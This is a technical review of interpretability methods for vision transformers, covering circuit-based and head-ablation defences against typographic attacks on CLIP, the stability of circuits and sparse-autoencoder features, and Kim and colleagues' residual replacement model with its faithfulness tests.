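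To weaken the attack, they averaged the difference that the text makes to each sender's normalised output at each patch position, which gives a direction $v_p$. They then removed part of the output $h_p$ along that direction:

$$h_p^{\text{steered}} = h_p - \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(c_p)\,v_p,\qquad c_p = \frac{\langle h_p, v_p\rangle}{\lVert v_p\rVert^2+\varepsilon}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero, and the ReLU leaves outputs unchanged if they point away from the text direction. The strength $\alpha$ is adjustable, and the reported figures use the value at which attack success falls by 90%. For large text, the rate at which the model chose the written word fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 57.0% to 55.8%. Since $\alpha$ was chosen to produce the first drop, the small loss on clean images is more informative. For text running along the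 image border like a frame, called bezel, accuracy on clean images fell much more, from 57.1% to 49.9%.

Steering an equal number of edges outside the circuit reduced attack success only after the model's general accuracy had fallen badly, which suggests that the circuits identify places where the text matters. The result is less clear on RoCOCO, a benchmark in which a model matches photographs to captions, some of which contain inserted danger words. Steering with the circuits for three weapon classes reduced the rate at which ordinary photographs retrieved a manipulated caption from 11.7% to between 4.9% and 5.7%, and average retrieval hardly declined. But steering the same number of random edges lowered the rate to about 9%, so roughly 40% of the improvement doesn't depend on finding the right circuit.

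In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) defend CLIP against the same attack without using any edges. They printed words at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of each head's attention from the [CLS] token to the patches fell on the text. Starting with the highest-scoring head, they switched heads off one at a time by setting to zero only what each head writes to the [CLS] token. They skipped any head whose removal didn't help against attacks, and stopped when ordinary accuracy had fallen by one percentage point or ten heads in a row had brought no gain. This selected 8 of the 144 heads in ViT-B. Making the selected heads attend more to the [CLS] token, and so less to the patches, also weakened the attack, which supports the idea that these heads carry the text's influence.

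The two groups used different images, numbers of classes and text placements, so their results are only roughly comparable. One way to compare them is to ask how much of the accuracy lost to the attack each defence recovers:

| Defence | Clean accuracy, before → after | Accuracy under attack, before → after | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Żukowska and colleagues, large text | 57.0% → 55.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 69% |
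| Żukowska and colleagues, small text | 57.1% → 55.7% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 64% |
| Żukowska and colleagues, bezel text | 57.1% → 49.9% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 47% |
| Hufe and colleagues, ViT-B | 74.4% → 75.0% | 46.9% → 66.8% | 73% |

On this measure, switching off eight heads works at least as well as steering a circuit and doesn't reduce clean accuracy. It also uses the same heads for every word, whereas Żukowska and colleagues extract a circuit for each one. But the edited ViT-B scored 30.5 points lower on a test of reading printed words, when choosing from a short list of candidates. A simple alternative, using a separate program to find and blur text, reached 68.5% under attack, slightly better than the edited model, but it has to run on every image.

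No one has yet measured a benefit from knowing the edges. Żukowska and colleagues don't compare their defence with Dyslexify, and they use the edges only to choose which senders to steer. Steering then changes a sender's output, and so changes what every later block receives from it. To test whether knowing the edges helps, one could steer the same number of senders, chosen by a score for single components, and compare the results. One could also restrict the change to the edges in the circuit, which no method based on single components can do.

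In the edge experiments, Żukowska and colleagues found that steering worked even when they used only the part of the circuit that feeds early layers. But Hufe and colleagues found that a linear classifier could decode the written word from the [CLS] token only in the second half of the network. Both results can be true if the patch tokens carry the word before it reaches the [CLS] token. A defence that switches off what the heads write to the [CLS] token leaves the text in the patch tokens, which many image-and-text assistants use directly.

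### Different circuits from different images

Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search 20 times per class, each time with a different sample of 128 images, and the resulting circuits varied. Their Jaccard similarity, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either, was typically between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.6, two circuits of 100 edges have 75 in common, whereas two random selections from 2,041 edges would share about five. Even so, a quarter of a published circuit might be different with another sample of images from the same class. Edges leaving attention heads for later blocks were the least stable, and most of them appeared in fewer than half the runs. This is a serious weakness for an account of the whole path, since only the heads move information between patches.

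Żukowska and colleagues attribute the variation to redundancy in the model, where several overlapping subgraphs can do the same job. C and D show how this could happen, since a small change in the images might decide which of the two edges survives. But agreement also rose steadily as the number of images grew from 8 to 128, so at least some of the variation comes from limited samples. Redundancy would make one edge of a pair appear mostly in runs where the other is missing, a pattern that can't be detected by counting how often each edge appears.

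Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to remove the unstable parts. They delete each image from the dataset with probability $p$, run a discovery method on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit only if the counts show, with high confidence, that its inclusion rate is above a threshold $\tau$. They leave out any component whose votes are too divided. The guarantee covers up to

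$$r = \left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or replacements of images. Their setting for vision, $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, gives $r = 1$, in datasets of 50 images.

If a single image is replaced, the replacement makes no difference in the 60% of draws where the procedure deletes that image anyway. In the other 40%, it could at worst reverse every vote, so an inclusion rate of 95% can fall no lower than 55%, which is still a majority. This is a little weaker than the theorem as worded, which is that the decision stays the same, because a component at 55% would miss the 95% threshold and drop out if someone repeated the whole procedure on the altered dataset.

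The practical gain from certification is small so far for vision transformers. Anani and colleagues certified edges only in GPT-2. They used EAP-IG to discover the circuits, and the certified circuits matched its accuracy on familiar prompts with 38% to 75% fewer edges. In ViT-B/16 they certified the MLPs' output channels, and the best accuracy was within about two points of the uncertified baseline. The gains were much larger in ResNet-101, a convolutional network, where the best circuits reached 95% accuracy instead of 83% with about half the components. Runs with different random seeds had an average overlap of 0.97, but they used the same images, so the figure isn't comparable with Vi-CD's 0.6 to 0.8.

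Certifying Vi-CD's circuits would take a lot of computation. Anani and colleagues save computation by calculating each image's scores once and reusing them, but Vi-CD can't do this because each pruning decision depends on the previous ones. Redundancy would also be a problem. If C's edge survives in half the runs and D's in the other half, both fall short of the threshold, and the certified circuit loses the yellow feathers.

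### Background and content

Because Vi-CD inpaints the object and leaves the background, its circuits exclude edges that carry only background information. If the model recognises zebras partly by the savannah, the edges that carry only the savannah have nearly the same values for the original and inpainted images. Corrupting them changes almost nothing, so Vi-CD removes them. Żukowska and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it keeps the circuit focused on the object. But it also means that the method misses background shortcuts, which are among the main things an explanation should reveal. Finding them would require keeping the zebra and changing the savannah.

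The background also makes the circuits look more self-sufficient than they are. In the toy graph, 2 of the final 6 units reach the logit through edges outside the circuit, which still carry the input's value for the empty savannah. In the real network, the 90% of edges that Vi-CD removes still carry the background of the image being tested. The remaining 10% are enough to recognise the object when that background is supplied, but they might not be enough if the other edges carried averages over many images instead.

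Even a perfectly stable circuit would not explain what each connection carries. Suppose the circuit contains an edge from head 3 of layer 5 to the MLP of layer 8. The pruning test shows that the zebra logit depends on what passes along this edge, which is a vector of 768 numbers for every patch. This vector could represent stripes, a mane, the outline of a leg or several of these at once. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* describes the lack of interpretations for nodes as the major downside of automated circuit discovery. Żukowska and colleagues propose combining edges with an analysis of neurons to find out what information each edge carries.

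## Interpretable features at every layer

Smaller nodes might make it easier to see what an edge carries, and neurons are the smallest nodes already in the model. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One CLIP neuron, for example, responds to motorhomes, yachts and cabriolets. An edge from a polysemantic neuron to a logit is therefore nearly as hard to interpret as an edge from a whole head. Kim and colleagues write in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* that vision transformers are more polysemantic than convolutional networks.

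### Superposition

The usual explanation is superposition: a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share them. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers per patch, and the network has to record whether the patch is green, round or striped. It can give each property its own direction, 120 degrees apart:

$$d_{\text{green}} = (1,\ 0),\qquad d_{\text{round}} = (-0.5,\ 0.87),\qquad d_{\text{striped}} = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

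A patch that is green with strength 4 gets the vector (4, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 4, −2 and −2, so ignoring negative scores gives the right answer. The first number alone would be ambiguous, because all three properties change it.

The properties interfere when several are present. If the patch is green with strength 4 and round with strength 3, its vector is (2.5, 2.60) and the scores are 2.5, 1 and −3.5. The two correct properties still score highest, but their scores are lower than their true strengths. Superposition therefore works well only if few features are active at a time, and sparse autoencoders rely on the same assumption to separate the features.

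### How a TopK sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. The TopK version that Kim and colleagues use computes

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big),\qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

where $x$ is a token's vector of $d$ numbers and $z$ has one entry for each of $f$ features, with $f$ usually much larger than $d$. The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ scores every feature, and TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the features' directions, and $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a learned offset. The remainder, $\epsilon = x - \hat x$, is the error term. Its size relative to the input is the fraction of variance unexplained:

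$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2}{\lVert x\rVert^2}$$

For the green and round patch, suppose an autoencoder uses the three directions above as both encoder and decoder, with no offset. With $k = 1$, it keeps only green and reconstructs (2.5, 0), which leaves 52% of the variance unexplained. With $k = 2$, it also keeps round and reconstructs (2, 0.87), which leaves 25% unexplained. It finds the right two features but underestimates their strengths. Training would adjust the encoder and decoder to reduce such errors over many tokens.

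Training mainly minimises $\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2$. Some features may stop firing, so Kim and colleagues add a second loss, with a weight of 1/32, that trains these "dead" features to predict the error term.

Increasing $k$ or $f$ improves the reconstruction, but a larger $k$ makes every token's description longer, and a larger $f$ gives researchers more features to label. Kim and colleagues tried a range of values and fitted a formula that predicts the loss from $k$ and $f$. The formula explained at least 99% of the variation in loss for every model and layer. For each layer, they then chose an autoencoder with an FVU below 0.15. Deeper layers generally needed a larger $k$ or more features to reach this threshold, except for the last two, which needed fewer.

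Images seem to need more active features than text. In *Prisma*, Joseph and colleagues trained SAEs with a penalty on activity instead of a fixed $k$. For CLIP ViT-B/32, these typically had several hundred to about 2,000 active features per patch, compared with 12 to 74 per token in GPT-2 small. Their TopK versions with $k$ = 64 and 128 still contained polysemantic features, so a higher $k$ may be necessary. The difference between the models may arise because CLIP has only about 50 patches to represent a whole image, while GPT-2 spreads its text over up to 1,024 tokens. Training methods developed for language may also not suit images very well.

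### What people see in the features

Kim and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream throughout three models: a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet labels, CLIP, and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. To show what a feature responds to, they displayed the individual patches that activated it most, as well as the usual whole images. This matters in early layers, where a feature may fire on a single patch and be unrelated to the rest of the image.

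To compare features with neurons, the researchers drew 640 of these displays per layer at random from both kinds. They rated each display as interpretable (1 point), maybe interpretable (0.5) or not interpretable (0), without knowing whether it showed a feature or a neuron. They then repeated the experiment with 16 students who had no background in mechanistic interpretability. Both groups rated features clearly more interpretable than neurons at every layer.

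Scores were lower in the middle layers than at either end. Middle-layer features often stood for things that are hard to put into words, such as the narrow space between two objects or a vanishing point. In many of these layers, the features also split into two groups, one that fired often and strongly and another that fired rarely and weakly.

These ratings show that people can find a common theme in a feature's strongest examples, but not that the theme is correct. In a stricter test, a second person would see only the description and predict where the feature fires in new images.

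The researchers also labelled 200 features per layer in each model, about 6,600 in all, and sorted them into categories such as line, colour, texture, object and background. Colours and lines dominated the early layers, while object parts and whole objects became common later. One feature in layer 5 of the supervised model, for example, fires on the foreheads of many different animals. The progression was much the same in CLIP and DINOv2, so it doesn't seem to depend on training with class labels.

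### Corners, curves and positions

Some early features show the effect of cutting the image into square patches. L0#5 (feature 5 in layer 0, the first layer) detects L-shaped corners that fit the patch grid, but doesn't fire when the same corner is split across several patches. A convolutional network would be less likely to have this problem because it slides its filters across the image in small steps. In a vision transformer, moving an object a few pixels can change which early features are active, even if the prediction stays the same.

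Curve detectors are well known from convolutional networks, and Kim and colleagues found similar features in the second layer of the supervised model. They drew synthetic images whose patches contained curves of different angles and curvatures, then plotted each feature's highest activation at every angle. These plots, called radial tuning curves, showed that each detector responds to its own range of angles and that together the detectors cover the full circle. Because the plots record only the highest activations, they show which curves can activate a detector but not how reliably. They are still better evidence than a label because the researchers controlled what was in the images. The paths leading to one of the detectors run from colour contrasts through simpler line detectors, which suggests a plausible origin for these features.

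For position detectors, the researchers measured how much a patch's location reveals about whether a feature fires:

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[r_p\log\frac{r_p}{r} + (1-r_p)\log\frac{1-r_p}{1-r}\right]$$

Here $T$ is the number of patches, $r_p$ is how often the feature fires at position $p$, and $r$ is how often it fires overall. A feature that fires equally often everywhere scores 0. With 196 patches and natural logarithms, a feature that always fires in a single row of 14 patches and nowhere else scores 0.26. Features that scored above 0.05 counted as position detectors. This threshold excludes the sharpest possible detector, a feature that always fires at one position and never elsewhere, which scores only 0.03.

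In early layers, position detectors tend to respond to particular rows, columns or patches. In deeper layers, they respond to broader areas, probably because attention mixes information from different positions. Together, the detectors cover the whole image, so a later feature could in principle combine "wheel" with "bottom left".

### How features develop during training

A trained network shows only the end of this development. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained a small 12-layer vision transformer on ImageNet for 300 epochs (passes through the data). They fitted SAEs with 960 features each to the [CLS] token at many combinations of epoch and layer, then compared features by how similarly those features ranked the 50,000 test images.

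A feature can seem to vanish because the SAE for that epoch failed to learn it. To reduce this risk, the researchers also applied each SAE to the activations from other epochs and layers, and used whichever method gave the better match. They counted a feature as having migrated if the layer where it was most detectable shifted by more than one during training.

Features rarely moved to deeper layers. At most about 4% of the features from any one epoch and layer did so. Features moved to earlier layers more often, especially early in training, by an average of about 2.5 layers where this movement was strongest. So information that first appears late in the network often becomes available in earlier layers. Deeper layers also settled earlier in training and more firmly than shallow ones.

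Features also became more specific to single classes. In the sample that Järve and colleagues classified, 70 of 825 active features (8%) were class-specific at epoch 1, 259 of 959 (27%) at epoch 100, and 461 of 1,406 (33%) at epoch 300. Most of the increase came in the first third of training. These numbers partly reflect the size of the dictionary, since 960 features can't include a separate one for each of 1,000 classes. The researchers think this limit may also explain why late-layer features were much more selective on a dataset with only ten broad classes.

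The study covers one small model and leaves out the patch tokens, where corners and curves would appear. It also didn't repeat training with different random seeds, so the migration pattern might not hold for other runs.

### Would another run find the same features?

Even on a finished network, training the SAE again can produce a different dictionary. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs several times on the same DINOv2 activations, changing only the random seed. When they matched the features of two runs as closely as possible, the pairs had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5. In one example, the second most important feature for "rabbit" had no good counterpart in another run, and its closest match had a similarity of 0.58. They conclude that, as a first approximation, half of the features recur and half are new. But an average of 0.5 could also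 mean that nearly every feature recurs in a distorted form.

Their proposed remedy was the archetypal SAE, which keeps each direction at or near a weighted average of real activations. Its dictionaries agreed much better across runs. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found that this was because the archetypal runs all started from the same dictionary. On DINOv2, the average distance between two runs (1 minus the cosine similarity) was 0.433 for ordinary SAEs with random starts and 0.243 for archetypal ones. When ordinary SAEs also shared a starting dictionary, the distance fell to 0.068. In a language model, archetypal SAEs with different starting points converged only about half as fast as ordinary ones.

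The vision experiment used only images of rabbits, so the exact distances may not generalise, but the objection doesn't depend on them. If two runs agree because they started in the same place, their agreement isn't evidence that the features belong to the network.

Features from two SAE runs can point the same way but fire on different parts of an image, so similar directions aren't enough to show that the runs learned the same features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an SAE identifiable only if independent runs yield approximately the same dictionary and the same activations. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested for this by removing a feature from the network's activations, separately removing its closest match from another run, and comparing how the removals changed the output. A pair passed if the squared difference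 between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. This is fairly lenient, since a match with the right effect at half the strength would just pass.

| Model and layer | Features in the SAE | Pairs that passed | Features that passed with all four other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | not reported |
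| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 58% |

SigLIP is a model similar to CLIP. When Li shuffled the matches among the trained features, none of the 4,608 pairs passed, so the successes aren't due to chance. The failures are harder to explain. Few of them seem to come from the second run splitting a feature into several, because few more pairs passed when the single match was replaced with a fitted combination of all the second run's features. At layer 6 of DINOv2, this raised the number of passes only from 304 to 345 out of 2,560.

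Halving the dictionary at layer 11 raised the pass rate from 41% to 70%, so the number of features affects which ones recur. Agreement was lowest in the middle of the network, where Kim and colleagues' raters also found features hardest to interpret. But the SAEs at that middle layer had far more active features per token than the others. Li also trained every SAE on only 4,000 images, so more data might improve agreement.

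These results mean that a named node in a circuit may exist in only one dictionary, so it would be sensible to check important nodes against a few independently trained SAEs. Li found that a simpler comparison, of what the two features add at the layer itself, predicted the outcome for about 99% of pairs, so the check needn't take much compute.

### Labels and what the network uses

A feature that recurs can still have the wrong label. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their annotation is subjective, although they cross-checked labels and grouped similar features to reduce errors. The patches where a feature is most active can also mislead, because attention brings in information from other patches. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a CLIP feature that seems to detect an open mouth but also needs eyes and a nose. *From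 Activation to Intervention* (2026) argues that changing the activations and observing the result gives more precise evidence of a feature's meaning than collecting top images. In Kim and colleagues' study, the curve detectors come closest to this standard, because the test varied the curves themselves.

A correct label still doesn't show that the network uses the feature. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that in vision transformers that count objects, the information that can be read from the activations doesn't always match the information that affects the answer. The study patched whole tokens, not SAE features, but the same mismatch could exist for features. SAE training rewards a feature for helping to reconstruct the activation, whether or not later layers respond to it. In the steering experiments on CLIP described earlier, most features had little effect on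 the output when researchers amplified them one at a time.

The measurements in *Prisma* show that how well an SAE reconstructs activations is only loosely related to how well it preserves the model's performance. One SAE explained only 72% of the variance in CLIP's patch tokens at layer 10. When its reconstruction replaced the original activations, the model kept 99% of the performance it would lose if they were set to zero. Much of the unexplained 28% evidently made little difference to the final classification.

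Inserting the reconstruction improved the model at some layers. At layer 7 of DINO, an earlier relative of DINOv2, it reduced the classification loss from 1.885 to 1.869. Joseph and colleagues suggest that the SAE may remove noise, which would help a classifier. But an explanation should reproduce the network's mistakes as well as its successes, so an FVU below 0.15 doesn't establish that the features preserve what matters for a prediction. Showing that requires intervening on the features and tracing the effects through the later layers to the logits.

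## The residual replacement model: construction and tests

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* connects the features of different layers into one graph. Kim and colleagues estimate how strongly each feature influences the features of the next layer, keep the ones that matter most for a prediction, and test the resulting circuit by ablation. They did this for the three models whose features they had labelled.

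### Nodes and edges

At each layer, the graph has one node for every SAE feature and one for the error term. These add up to the original residual stream, which the network's own attention and MLP blocks still use to compute the next layer. The model therefore behaves exactly as before until someone ablates a node.

Edges run only between adjacent layers, unlike in a graph of heads and MLPs. This is because the nodes describe the residual stream, which at any layer contains everything later layers can use. If the network detects yellow in layer 1 and uses it in layer 9, the graph shows a chain of "yellow" features, one per layer. An edge in this chain looks the same whether a block computed something new or the residual connection carried the old content forward.

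Kim and colleagues then average each feature's activation over all tokens, so the graph has one "yellow" node per layer instead of one per patch. This makes the graph much smaller. Some features in their circuits are numbered above 3,000, so suppose each layer has 3,072 features and an error term. There are then about 9.4 million possible edges between two adjacent layers. With separate nodes for each of the 197 tokens, there would be about 366 billion.

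Attention heads and MLPs have no nodes of their own and affect the graph only through the gradients that determine each edge's strength. The published circuits run from L0 to L10, so the final block, which lies between the last features and the logits, also enters only through its gradient. No edges connect the L0 features to the pixels, so readers have to interpret those features from pictures of the patches where they fire.

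### The importance of an edge

For an upstream feature $u$ and a downstream feature $d$ in the next layer, the estimated importance of the edge is

$$\mathbf{I}(u \to d) = \nabla_d m\;\nabla_u d\;(u - u')$$

Here $m$ is the logit of the target class minus the average logit of all classes. Subtracting the average removes changes that raise every logit equally, since these don't affect the predicted probabilities.

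The difference $u - u'$ is how much more active the upstream feature is on this image than its median over the dataset. A feature that fires on fewer than half of the tokens has a median of zero, so for most features the difference is just the activation. The slope $\nabla_u d$ is how much $d$ rises for each unit of $u$, and $\nabla_d m$ is how much the class score rises for each unit of $d$. The product of all three estimates how much the class score would fall, through $d$ alone, if $u$ were set to its median. This is attribution patching applied to a single path, and it is likewise less accurate where the network's response is nonlinear.

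Suppose the image shows a lemon. The upstream layer has two active features, "oval" with activation 2 and "yellow" with activation 4, and all medians are zero. The downstream features and the class score are

$$\text{citrus} = 1.5\cdot\text{oval} + 0.25\cdot\text{yellow} = 4,\qquad \text{surface} = 1\cdot\text{yellow} = 4$$

$$m = 1.5\cdot\text{citrus} + 1\cdot\text{surface} = 10$$

where "surface" is short for a feature that detects yellow surfaces. The four edges are then:

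| Edge | $\nabla_d m$ | $\nabla_u d$ | $u-u'$ | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval → citrus | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| yellow → citrus | 1.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.5 |
| oval → surface | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| yellow → surface | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

They add up to the full score of 10 only because everything in the example is linear.

### Searching backwards from the class

The search starts in the last layer, where it selects the $k$ features with the highest importance for the target class. In the layer before, it scores each feature by the sum of its edges to the features already selected and keeps the top $k$. It repeats this step until it reaches L0.

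Earlier methods for language models ranked features differently. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), for example, scores a node by its estimated effect on the output through every route, including routes through features outside the circuit. Kim and colleagues call this node-based selection and their own method edge-based.

The lemon example shows the difference when $k = 1$. In the last layer, citrus contributes 1.5 · 4 = 6 and surface contributes 4, so both methods select citrus. Node-based selection then sums all the edges from each upstream feature, which gives 4.5 for oval and 5.5 for yellow, so it selects yellow. Edge-based selection counts only the edges to citrus, which gives 4.5 for oval and 1.5 for yellow, so it selects oval. Yellow matters more to the prediction overall, but mostly through surface, which the circuit leaves out, so a circuit of yellow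 and citrus would present a weak link as the main explanation.

Because the scores are signed, edges can cancel. If an upstream feature adds 3 to the class score through one selected feature and subtracts 3 through another, its total is zero and the search is likely to drop it, even though it affects both selected features.

The exact cut-off matters little. Kim and colleagues also tried keeping a fixed percentage of each dictionary's features, and adding features until their total importance passed a threshold. Neither method changed faithfulness by more than one percentage point in any model.

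### Fewer backward passes

Although the finished graph has one node per feature, the gradients still run between individual tokens. The importance of an edge is therefore a sum over every pair of an upstream token $i$ and a downstream token $j$:

$$\mathbf{I}(u\to d) = \sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\nabla_{d_j}m\;\nabla_{u_i}d_j\;(u_i-u_i')$$

One backward pass gives the gradient of a single number with respect to everything it was computed from, so computing these terms directly would take a separate pass for each downstream feature at each token. For $T$ tokens and $f$ features, that is $T \times f$ passes per layer. With 197 tokens and 3,072 features, it is about 605,000 passes per layer.

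Since only the sum matters, Kim and colleagues change the order of the calculation, using what is known as the Jacobian-vector product trick:

$$\mathbf{I}(u\to d) = \sum_{i=1}^{T}\nabla_{u_i}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{T}(\nabla_{d_j}m)\,d_j\Big](u_i-u_i')$$

The method combines a downstream feature's activations at all tokens into one number, weighting each by how much it affects the class score and treating the weights as constants. A single backward pass from that number covers every upstream feature at every token.

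In an example image with two patches, the class score rises by 2 for each unit of $d$ at patch 1 and by 0.5 for each unit at patch 2. The upstream feature $u$ exceeds its median by 3 at patch 1 and by 1 at patch 2. The slopes from $u$ to $d$ are 1 within patch 1, 0.5 from patch 2 to patch 1, 0 from patch 1 to patch 2, and 2 within patch 2. The pair-by-pair calculation gives 6 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 8. The faster calculation starts from $2d_1 + 0.5d_2$, whose slope with respect to $u$ is 2 at either patch, and gives 2 · 3 + 2 · 1 = 8. The totals match, but the faster calculation doesn't show that three quarters of the effect stayed within patch 1.

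This cuts the number of passes per layer from $T \times f$ to $f$, which makes the computation about 200 times faster. Computing all the edges for one image takes a few seconds on a single graphics card.

### Correcting the gradients

The other problem is that gradients in vision transformers are unreliable. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, trace this to a property that transformers lack. They call a function FullGrad-complete if multiplying each input and each bias by its gradient, and adding up the results, gives back the output exactly:

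$$f(x) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\,x + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_i}\,b_i$$

where the fractions are matrices of derivatives and the $b_i$ are the biases. Ordinary convolutional networks with ReLU activations have this property because, close to any given input, they act as a linear map plus a constant. Transformers don't, because they multiply and divide activations by one another.

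Multiplication makes the contributions too large. If $f(x) = x\cdot x$ and $x = 3$, the output is 9 and the gradient is 6, so input times gradient gives 18, twice the output. Division can make the contributions sum to zero. Dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives a first output of 0.6. The gradient of that output is 0.128 with respect to the first input and −0.096 with respect to the second, so the contributions are 0.384 and −0.384.

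Layer normalisation has the same effect. Doubling a vector doesn't change its normalised version, so the gradient along the vector itself is almost zero. Each attention and MLP block normalises its input from the stream, so the contributions that pass through a block nearly cancel out, however large the block's output is. The residual connection skips the normalisation and keeps its full contribution. Uncorrected gradients are therefore likely to favour content that the network merely carries forward.

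Mehri and colleagues correct this by treating some quantities as constants during the backward pass. In layer normalisation, they hold the denominator constant. With the length fixed at 5 in the example above, the contributions become 0.6 and 0, which add up to the output. In attention, they hold the attention weights constant, so gradients flow only through the content the heads move. In GELU, which multiplies its input by a gate that depends on the same input, they hold the gate constant. The forward pass stays the same, so the model's predictions don't change.

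They developed LibraGrad for heatmaps of important pixels, and tested it by hiding the most influential patches first and measuring how much the predictions worsened. With a ViT-B on ImageNet images, LibraGrad raised one standard method's score from 44.2 to 63.1, compared with 26.5 for random heatmaps. On another model, EVA2-S, the full correction scored 71.7. The score fell to 49.9 without the correction for layer normalisation and to 65.2 without the one for attention. Removing the correction for the activation function hardly changed the score.

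Kim and colleagues' SAEs divide each activation by its standard deviation before encoding it and multiply the reconstruction by the same number afterwards. To use the method on features, they hold that number constant too. They leave out the bias terms, so the contributions of the features and error terms don't add up exactly to the class score. When Mehri and colleagues left out the biases in EVA2-S, their score fell by only 0.2 points.

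The correction changes $\nabla_u d$ from a true slope to something closer to the share of $d$ that can be assigned to $u$ when the attention weights, gates and denominators are held fixed. A feature may matter because it makes a head attend to a different patch, but the corrected edge does not count that effect. The correction is worthwhile only if circuits chosen this way hold up when researchers ablate real activations, which the tests measure.

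### Three tests on the lemon

Kim and colleagues measured faithfulness with the formula from the first section, setting every node outside the circuit to its median. Marks and colleagues used the mean, which gives a slightly different baseline. For a feature that fires on 2% of tokens with strength 5, the mean is 0.1 and the median is 0.

Completeness applies the same formula to the rest of the graph after removing the circuit, so a low value means that the prediction depended on the circuit. Kim and colleagues report 1 minus completeness, so higher is better.

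Both of these measure only the final score. Kim and colleagues add a test that they call causality, which examines the layers in between. They ablate the circuit's nodes at layer $\ell$ and measure by what fraction the circuit's nodes at a later layer $\ell'$ fall:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{d_i-\tilde d_i}{d_i}$$

Here $d_1$ to $d_n$ are the activations of the circuit's nodes at the later layer, and $\tilde d_i$ is the value of $d_i$ after the ablation. They average the result over all pairs of layers. A fractional drop makes sense only for values that can't be negative, so they don't apply this test to neurons.

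The two lemon circuits score as follows:

| Test | yellow and citrus (node-based) | oval and citrus (edge-based) |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 15% | 45% |
| 1 − completeness | 100% | 60% |
| Causality | 25% | 75% |

If only oval and citrus are intact, citrus falls to 3 and the class score to 4.5, so faithfulness is 45%. If only yellow and citrus are intact, citrus falls to 1 and the score to 1.5. This second circuit shows that a circuit can be necessary for a prediction while explaining very little of it. It is less faithful than the first but gets a perfect score for completeness, because removing yellow also deactivates the surface feature and leaves nothing of the prediction.

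### One score for every circuit size

Larger circuits are usually more faithful, so the scores depend on $k$. Kim and colleagues run each test at eleven sizes (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100% of the number of features in the largest dictionary) and report the area under the curve. The sizes come from *MIB*, a benchmark for language models by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), which calculates the area by joining the measured points with straight lines.

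If Kim and colleagues calculate the area in the same way, large circuits dominate the result. Half of the weight falls on circuits with 50 to 100% of the features, and only 1% on circuits with at most 1% of them. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with 2% of the features and everything with 5% would still score 96.5%. A method that recovered nothing until it included every feature would score 25%, because a straight line connects the last two points.

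The published figures fit this reading well. Random neuron circuits score between 24.7% and 25.0% on faithfulness. One score is as low as 23.0%, though, so the actual calculation may differ in some detail.

Kim and colleagues also clamp every measurement to between 0 and 1. Without this limit, faithfulness can exceed 1 if a circuit leaves out features that count against the class. Suppose the supporting features add 14 to the lemon score and a "tennis ball" feature subtracts 4. The full model scores 10, while a circuit without the tennis ball feature scores 14, so its faithfulness is 1.4.

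Mueller and colleagues use two measures because people want different things from a circuit. The area under the curve rewards values above 1 and suits a search for whatever supports the behaviour. The area between the curve and 1 penalises those values and suits an account of everything the model does. Kim and colleagues want circuits that reflect the model's original behaviour and regard values above 1 as undesirable, so they clamp them to 1. But this gives a circuit at 1.4 a perfect score, while a circuit at 0.6, which is equally far from the model, still scores 0.6.

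*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) notes that a method can score badly on the second of these measures for correctly finding components that count against the answer, because including them lowers faithfulness. The search for residual-stream features mostly avoids such components because the formula ranks features by signed importance. This makes the circuits less useful for explaining mistakes, where the features that lowered the correct class's score may be the interesting ones.

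### Results on 1,500 images

Kim and colleagues tested circuits on 1,500 random images from the ImageNet validation set. The "naive" circuit in this table uses node-based selection and ordinary gradients, and the two rows below it add the improvements one after the other. Each cell gives percentages for the supervised ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP, in that order.

| Circuit | Faithfulness | Causality | 1 − completeness |
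|---|---|---|---|
| Features, random | 30.2 / 27.5 / 27.0 | 35.6 / 33.9 / 31.1 | 78.1 / 90.1 / 84.4 |
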